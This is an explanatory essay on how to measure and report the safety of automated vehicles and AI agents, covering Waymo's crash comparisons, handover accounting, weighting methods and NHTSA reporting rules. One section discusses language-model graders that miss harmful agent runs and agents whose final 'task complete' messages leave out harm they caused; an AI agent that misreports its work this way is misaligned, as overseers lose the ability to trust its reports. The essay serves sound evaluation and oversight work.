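Waymo's researchers, led by K. D. Kusano, compared outcomes that should appear in both kinds of record, such as injuries and airbag deployments, instead of discarding minor robotaxi crashes. They also adjusted the human injury rate for crashes that nobody reported. Over 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than in their human benchmark. A later paper covering 56.7 million miles divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

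Waymo's latest figures, for 271.3 million miles, use the same approach. The 82% reduction in injury crashes relies on the adjustment for unreported ones, and Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit its cities. The reduction in crashes where an airbag opened in any vehicle is also 82%, without such an adjustment. Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, so neither unreported injuries nor empty seats can explain that reduction.

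The human benchmark remains open to dispute. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 in Teoh and colleagues' data. Without the adjustment for underreporting, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy parts of the city where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues' data cover a region that includes Oakland. Waymo's weighting makes more sense for measuring the skill of its cars, but it relies on a statistical model of local risk.

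Waymo's current rate of 0.67 includes injuries that somebody merely alleged, while Teoh and colleagues' overall human rate of 1.49 includes only injuries known to the police. This comparison is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, but Waymo's rate is still 55% lower, or 47% lower in San Francisco alone. The years and cities don't match exactly, so neither percentage is a good estimate of Waymo's safety, but the direction of the result does not depend on Waymo's benchmark.

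The figure for the worst crashes is more sensitive to missing records. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three instead of 58. It counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash as unknown if it has not obtained the report by publication. Three more confirmed cases would double Waymo's count, though the reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

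Insurance claims offer evidence that doesn't depend on how Waymo describes a crash. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of recent car models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference. But Waymo took part in the study.

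Mistakes in how crashes are counted can also make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are. Waymo warns against comparing the number of its cars in crashes with the number of crashes among human drivers, because one crash often involves several vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles would match the human average, but it would look about 75% worse if compared with the rate of 1.9 crashes.

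### When another AI does the grading

Software agents produce more runs than people can read, so developers often use a language model to classify which ones did harm. The record of harm then consists of the model's classifications, and its accuracy depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity.

In an invented example, a grader labels 200 of an agent's 10,000 runs as harmful, for a reported rate of 2.0%. People check all 200 and confirm that 180 are harmful. They also check a random sample of 1,000 of the other 9,800 runs and find 20 harmful runs that the grader missed. That is 2% of the sample, which implies about 196 missed harms in total. The corrected rate is (180 + 196) / 10,000, or about 3.8%.

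The grader was right about 90% of the runs it labelled harmful and 98% of those labelled harmless, but it missed about half of the harm. If people had checked only the runs labelled harmful, they would have found the 20 false alarms and lowered the rate to 1.8%, which is further from the truth. Most of the correction comes from the tedious work of reading a random sample of the apparently harmless runs.

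An estimate from such a sample is also uncertain. With 20 harmful runs in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate is about 3.0% to 4.8%, which is entirely above the grader's 2.0%. Even if people found no harmful runs among the 1,000, there could still be about 30 missed harms in the other runs. If harm is very rare, people can check more of the runs that seem risky, such as those that deleted files, provided they then weight each checked run to account for the uneven sampling.

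Comparing agents requires a separate sample for each one. Suppose a second agent also causes harm in 376 of 10,000 runs, but leaves obvious error messages that help the grader catch 80% of it. With the same 20 false alarms, the grader labels about 321 of its runs as harmful. The first agent looks 38% safer only because its mistakes are harder to notice. For the same reason, a sensitivity measured on an older version of an agent may be wrong for the new one.

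Grading errors can be large in published tests too. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the grader counted about twice as many early failures in a sample of GPT-4o's runs as people did. If that holds for all of GPT-4o's runs, about 22% of them reached the risky point but were never scored on what the agent did there. The published unsafe rate among runs that reached that point was 65.8%, but the actual rate could then be anywhere from 47%, if all the unscored runs were safe, to 76%, if all of them were unsafe.

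Jang's crash reports provide a real example of the correction. The percentages imply that the model labelled about ten of 243 crashes as ones in which the automated car did the striking, of which seven were correct and about three were false alarms. Its sensitivity was therefore 27% and its specificity nearly 99%. Putting those figures and the observed 4.1% into Rogan and Gladen's formula gives back the original 10.7%. This match is guaranteed because the error rates come from the same 243 crashes. The correction would be useful for new crashes without a reliable label, but only if the model had the same error rates on them.

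Details that should not matter can also change a grader's verdict. Jang made small changes to 50 crash descriptions. In 14% of the tests, changing only the operator's name changed whether the model classified the crash as reportable. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, but developers should test for this effect if their grader is told which company built each agent.

People who check a grader's work need more evidence than the grader had. Jang's model labelled 20 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury as not reportable, and in 18 of those the description never mentioned the injury. A person checking those 18 labels against the same descriptions would have made the same mistake and found nothing wrong. For a software agent, the equivalent of the crash description is a final message saying that the task is complete. To find harm that the message leaves out, the checker has to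 look at the files, emails and accounts as the agent left them.

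## Which analysis answers which question, and what should a safety claim report?

A company that has recorded every crash, error and handover correctly still has to decide which of them to count in its safety rate, and that depends on what the reader wants to know. It can apply drug regulators' five strategies for interrupted treatment to handovers. The last column of the table gives each strategy's result for the invented system that started 100,000 episodes and handed over 2,000 of them.

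| Strategy | Question it answers | Data it needs | How it can mislead | Result per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all later harm (treatment policy) | How much harm follows when people use the system as they do now? | The outcome of every episode, including what happened after the handover | It credits the system with harm that people prevented | 1.58 |
| Estimate what would have happened without the handover (hypothetical) | How much harm would the software cause if nobody stepped in? | Replays, or detailed records of the situation before each handover | It rests on assumptions that nobody can fully check | 2.98 |
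| Count the handover itself as a failure (composite) | How often does the system fail to finish safely by itself? | The number of handovers, and the harm in completed episodes | It treats a routine handover like a crash | 20.98 |
| Count harm only while the system is on (while on treatment) | How much harm happens before anyone takes over? | The system's own logs and a record of harm up to the handover | It stops counting when the danger may be greatest | 0.98 |
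| Study only episodes that the system would always finish (principal stratum) | How do the system and people compare on work the system can finish? | Knowledge of which episodes in the human group the system would have finished | Nobody can identify those episodes in the human group | 1.00 for the system, unknown for people |

(The 0.98 assumes that all 60 harms in handed-over episodes came after the handover.)

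The last strategy resembles the completed-only rate, but it must compare the system with people on the same episodes, those the system would complete. People's rate of 1.30 harms per 1,000 episodes covers all 100,000 episodes, including the hard ones. Suppose 30 of their 130 harms happen in the 2,000 episodes that the system would hand over. On the other 98,000, people cause 100 harms, or 1.02 per 1,000, so the system's advantage shrinks from 23% to 2%.

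Hernán and colleagues prefer to define a study's population by facts that anyone can observe at the start. For example, a carmaker could limit its claim to daytime trips on dry highways and count every trip that began that way, even if the driver later took over. A buyer can tell in advance whether a trip fits that description, but not whether it will end without a handover.

### Letting similar trips stand in for the missing ones

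Waymo replayed each disengagement to estimate what would have happened without its test drivers. An analyst who can't run the software may be able to use *inverse probability of censoring weighting*, a method from clinical trials. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* describes how it works when patients in a comparison group switch to the new drug. Analysts stop following each patient at the switch and give more weight to similar patients who haven't switched.

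Suppose drivers start 10,000 trips with driver assistance on, and they take over more often in snow. The method has four steps:

1. Record whatever affects both the chance of a takeover and the risk of a crash. In this example, that is only the weather.
2. Estimate the probability that a trip continues without a takeover. It is 0.9 in clear weather and 0.5 in snow.
3. Give each finished trip a weight of 1 divided by that probability. A finished trip in snow gets a weight of 2, so it represents itself and one similar trip in which the driver took over.
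4. Add up the weighted crashes and divide by the number of trips started.

| Weather | Trips started | Finished without a takeover | Weight | Crashes in finished trips | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 7,200 | 1.11 | 36 | 40 |
| Snow | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,200 | | 76 | 120 |

The completed-only rate is 76 crashes in 8,200 trips, or 9.3 per 1,000. The weighted rate is 12.0 per 1,000. It estimates the system-alone rate, so it excludes crashes that happened after a takeover and can't replace the all-episode rate.

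Real analyses repeat the second step for each stretch of time, as Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*. If a trip has a 0.9 chance of continuing through its first half and a 0.5 chance of continuing through its second, the chance of finishing is 0.45 and the weight is 2.2. The records also have to be frequent enough to capture the cause of each takeover. A log with one reading a minute of the gap to the car ahead will miss most of the situations that make drivers brake.

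The method fails if nobody recorded what caused the takeovers. Suppose drivers in snow took over mainly when they felt the tyres slip, which the log doesn't show, and 200 of those 1,000 trips would have ended in a crash without a takeover. The weighted estimate includes only 40 crashes for these trips, because there were 40 in the 1,000 snowy trips that drivers left alone. The true system-alone crash rate is therefore 28.0 per 1,000 trips, while the weighted estimate is 12.0. More trips of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. The usual checks don't help much either because, as Noma points out, they can show only whether groups are alike in what someone measured.

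Weighting also fails if drivers always take over in snow, because no snowy trips without a takeover remain to represent the others. It becomes unreliable well before that. If only four of the 2,000 snowy trips finished without a takeover, each would have a weight of 500, and a single crash would count as 500 crashes. An alert driver who sees a collision coming will nearly always take over, so there may be very few trips without a takeover to represent the situations that matter most.

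The records may also stop too early. In the drug trial that *A cautionary tale* examines, researchers routinely collected information only until a patient's disease got worse. Similarly, a vehicle log that ends at the disengagement can help estimate the weights, but it can't show what happened next.

In simulations by Xuan and colleagues, weighting did better than simply ending observation in most scenarios, even when the weights left out some relevant information. The exception was an unusual case in which two biases cancelled out. In driving, for example, takeovers in snow remove dangerous driving from the record, while takeovers for parking may remove mostly harmless driving. If the two effects balanced, correcting only for snow would make the estimate worse.

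### When is a completed-only rate fair?

The completed-only rate suits someone who already has a completed result, like the doctor with a finished eye-screening grade. If a car's instructions tell drivers to take over in snow, its maker can reasonably object to a rate that counts those takeovers as failures.

People usually have to decide whether to use a system before they know whether it will finish a task. Xuan and colleagues left the naive version of per-protocol analysis out of their simulations because they considered it indefensible to drop participants who depart from their treatment partway through.

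A company can also lower its completed-only rate by handing over more often. Suppose the invented system hands over another 1,000 of its riskiest episodes. These episodes include 40 of its 98 harms, and the people who take over prevent none of them. The completed-only rate falls from 1.00 to 0.60, although just as many people are harmed as before.

A completed-only rate is fair if the company limits its claim to completed episodes, gives the number of handovers, and follows up on what happened in them. For the invented system, two sentences would be enough: "The system finished 98,000 of the 100,000 episodes it started, and 98 of those ended in harm. It handed over the other 2,000, and 60 of those ended in harm." Without the 60, a reader couldn't tell how dangerous the excluded episodes were.

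Even then, newspapers and advertisements may repeat only the first sentence, so the completed-only rate belongs more in a manual for doctors or engineers than in a headline for the public. A headline that compares the system with people should use people's rate on the same kind of episode.

### What a reader should find

Clinical trial reports usually include a flow diagram that accounts for every patient who entered. A safety claim for an AI system should likewise account for every episode started. Suppose the company in the example could trace only 1,800 of its 2,000 handovers and found harm in 54 of those 1,800.

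| How the episode ended | Episodes | Harm | No harm | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system finished | 98,000 | 98 | 97,902 | 0 |
| A person took over | 1,500 | 45 | 1,405 | 50 |
| The system stopped or handed over | 500 | 9 | 341 | 150 |
| All episodes started | 100,000 | 152 | 99,648 | 200 |

Harm after handovers should have its own rows, as it does here, so that readers can calculate the rate they need. Unknown outcomes should also be visible. The all-episode rate is 1.52 per 1,000 if none of the 200 unknown episodes ended in harm and 3.52 if all of them did. Both exceed the human rate of 1.30, so this system is less safe than people whatever happened in the unknown episodes.

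If the company uses an attribution window, it should publish results for several window lengths. Suppose 30 of the 54 known harms happened within five seconds of the handover, 14 between five and 30 seconds, and 10 later. A five-second window would count 30 harms, and a 30-second window would count 44.

| Count harm until | Harm per 1,000 episodes | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| The handover | 0.98 | 25% less |
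| 5 seconds later | 1.28 | 2% less |
| 30 seconds later | 1.42 | 9% more |
| The end of the episode | 1.52 | 17% more |

A company that saw this table before choosing its window could truthfully report any of the four results. It should therefore choose its window, its subgroups, and its definitions of harm and of a routine handover before seeing the data. If a system is no safer than people in any of 20 subgroups, and each independent comparison has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%.

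*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) recommends that companies publish their human benchmarks in advance, ideally before their cars have driven any miles. It suggests including the research questions, data sources, crash outcomes, planned adjustments, and an estimate of when there will be enough data for a statistically significant result. Outside experts could then object to a benchmark before anyone knew whom it favoured.

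They also want companies to choose in advance the *reporting window*, the period of driving that the analysis covers. The window could be the lifetime of one software version, the latest few million miles, or everything since launch. They recommend publishing results for more than one period. All five authors work for Waymo, which already publishes the mileage they ask its competitors to release, but their advice would constrain Waymo too.

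Leaving out the first weeks after a launch also needs a justification. Medical researchers sometimes exclude events that happen too soon after treatment for the drug to have caused them. Noma accepts this but warns against excluding an early period just because its results are inconvenient.

### The RAVE checklist and the evaluation contract

Vehicle researchers already have a checklist for some of this. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues' *RAVE Checklist* (2025) gives fifteen recommendations for studies that compare the crash records of automated vehicles with a benchmark. (RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.) It came out of a two-day working group in January 2024, according to IIHS's *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research* (2024). The checklist's contributors came from Waymo, Cruise, insurers, universities and IIHS, so they included both companies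 with an interest in the results and independent researchers.

The recommendations cover a study's quality, transparency and interpretation. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues consider two especially important: the human and automated crashes must meet the same definition, and the driving must be comparable. In their San Francisco example, one company's automated cars drove during early testing in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, the cars moved to busier areas, and the human benchmark for their driving rose to more than 30% above that average. A fixed county benchmark would have made the cars look too safe at first and too dangerous later.

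RAVE covers the crash rates of highly automated vehicles. It wasn't written for a driver-assistance system that hands control back to its owner, an eye-screening program that returns no grade, or a software agent that stops halfway through a task. A study of crashes alone also can't show how many collisions a test driver prevented. An international standard based partly on RAVE is in preparation and could be a chance to add rules for harm after a handover.

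Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract* intended for any deployed AI system. Evaluators start with the claim they want to make, then state what would have to be true for their data to support it. The contract covers five possible mismatches between data and claim. None is specifically about handovers, but each raises a question about them.

| Mismatch | What the evaluator must do | Question about handovers |
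|---|---|---|
| Construct | Define the ability being judged, and show that the outcome measures it | Is the claim about the software alone, or the software with its supervisor? |
| Exposure | State the opportunities for harm | Do the miles or tasks before a handover count? |
| Domain | State the conditions that the claim covers | Do people usually take over in those conditions? |
| Capture | Document how people record and classify events | Does anyone record what happens after a handover? |
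| Governance | State who holds the data, who chose the comparison and who can check it | Who decides which handovers were routine? |

The contract is broader than RAVE but less practical. It contains no formula, attribution window or method for missing outcomes, and Lin and colleagues say it still has to be turned into a working procedure. A company could satisfy much of it by disclosing that it counts only crashes with the system switched on. That would be honest, but it wouldn't let a reader calculate the all-episode rate, as the flow table would.

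The operator usually holds the best data but also has the strongest interest in the result, and neither document can solve this problem by itself. Lin and colleagues suggest outside audits, independent replication, and controlled access to data that a company can't publish.

### An early warning, not a ranking

NHTSA is the US road safety regulator. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, describes the Standing General Order, under which it collects crash reports, as an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects. The order is not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons of companies' safety.

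Because the reports serve as an early warning, companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of hearing about them, even if they haven't verified the allegation. NHTSA doesn't want to add independent verification because that would delay the reports, and it can ask for more information if a crash looks suspicious. This makes sense for finding defects, but the files therefore mix confirmed facts with allegations.

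The reporting rules also differ by type of system. A company must report a crash in which a vehicle needed a tow if an automated driving system was involved, but if the car had only driver assistance, a tow alone does not make the crash reportable. Many crashes that cause only property damage are also reportable only for automated driving systems. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for those systems and 3,704 for driver assistance. These totals don't show which type of system is safer, because they cover different kinds of crash and very different amounts of driving.

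Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Since the 2025 revision, companies no longer have to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit their stationary car. The number of reports could fall for that reason alone.

NHTSA declined to add mileage to the order because that would change its purpose and increase the work. It also declined to add reports of near misses. It kept the 30-second window to allow for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about whether the automation is on. This also makes new reports easier to compare with old ones. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will reconsider the window then.

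In the letter from Senator Markey's office, Markey and Blumenthal reply that NHTSA's description "also confirms the problem" that companies use safety statistics to promote their cars while the regulator lacks the data to check them. The senators want NHTSA to collect data on mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, along with the methods behind companies' public claims. They also want reports of incidents without a crash, such as cars blocking ambulances or illegally passing school buses.

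NHTSA is right about which conclusions its data can support, but as the senators point out, this leaves a gap. Mileage data would help fill it, though it wouldn't show what happened after a handover or make the reporting rules the same for every system. A separate mileage report might be better than a longer crash form, because companies could still file crash reports quickly, even if incomplete.

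### Cost, confidentiality and blame

NHTSA estimates that the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, at about two hours per report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group, calls this much too low because manufacturers have to review every crash they hear about to see whether it is reportable. Under a separate rule, they submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. Checking each one for half an hour would add 9,000 hours. The total would average about 256 hours for each of the 110 companies that NHTSA expects to report, or a little over six weeks of one person's time. The burden would fall unevenly and will grow as more cars have driver assistance.

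Reporting mileage as well need not add much work for companies with automated driving systems. If each of the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report crashes of those systems spent two hours a month on a mileage return, they would spend about 1,600 hours a year in total, or 8% of NHTSA's estimate. Makers of driver assistance systems would find it harder, because many of their cars record little about when the system is on.

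Following up every handover could be far more expensive, but a company can follow up a random sample instead. In the original invented example, a sample of 500 of the 2,000 handovers would be expected to include about 15 harms. Because the sample is random, the company can apply its results to the rest. The 95% confidence interval for the all-episode rate would be about 1.35 to 1.96 per 1,000, entirely above the human rate. Without random sampling, the company would need about 1,100 follow-ups to reach the same conclusion. For driver assistance, where crashes are much rarer and handovers far more common, it would be cheaper to start with police and insurance records of crashes and check whether the system had recently been on.

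Confidentiality justifies withholding some kinds of data more than others. A record of every trip's route could reveal where passengers live, and detailed logs could help a competitor. Waymo avoids the first problem by publishing mileage totals for small areas of the map. NHTSA can't lawfully release personal information or genuine business secrets, but it tells companies in its order that most of the crash information isn't confidential. According to the senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes. The totals in a flow table would reveal how much people use a system, which a company might prefer to hide, but very little about how the software works.

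A trusted intermediary can handle more sensitive data. In a partnership called PARTS, carmakers with nearly 70% of the US market pool their driver-assistance data through MITRE, a separate organisation that protects their identities and trade secrets. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend such partnerships. The pooled data is useful for finding out whether a type of technology works, but because the results are anonymous, a buyer can't use them to choose between two companies.

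The Alliance also wants NHTSA to stop collecting reports on Level 2 systems because the driver has to stay attentive and in control. If the order continues, the Alliance wants a five-second window, in line with a United Nations regulation used in Europe. Its concern about blame is understandable, since a 30-second window will include some crashes that the system had nothing to do with.

But a report to NHTSA is not a finding of fault. The agency says reports about Level 2 systems have informed many investigations, some of which might not have happened if manufacturers had decided for themselves when the driver was to blame. A five-second window would exclude more unrelated crashes, but also some that the software caused.

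If a company thinks its safety rate unfairly includes crashes caused by human error, it can publish a second rate that covers only crashes in which its vehicle was at fault. It would have to apply the same test to the human drivers in the comparison. One way to do this is to use insurance liability claims, because they cover both groups and the company's engineers don't decide who was responsible.
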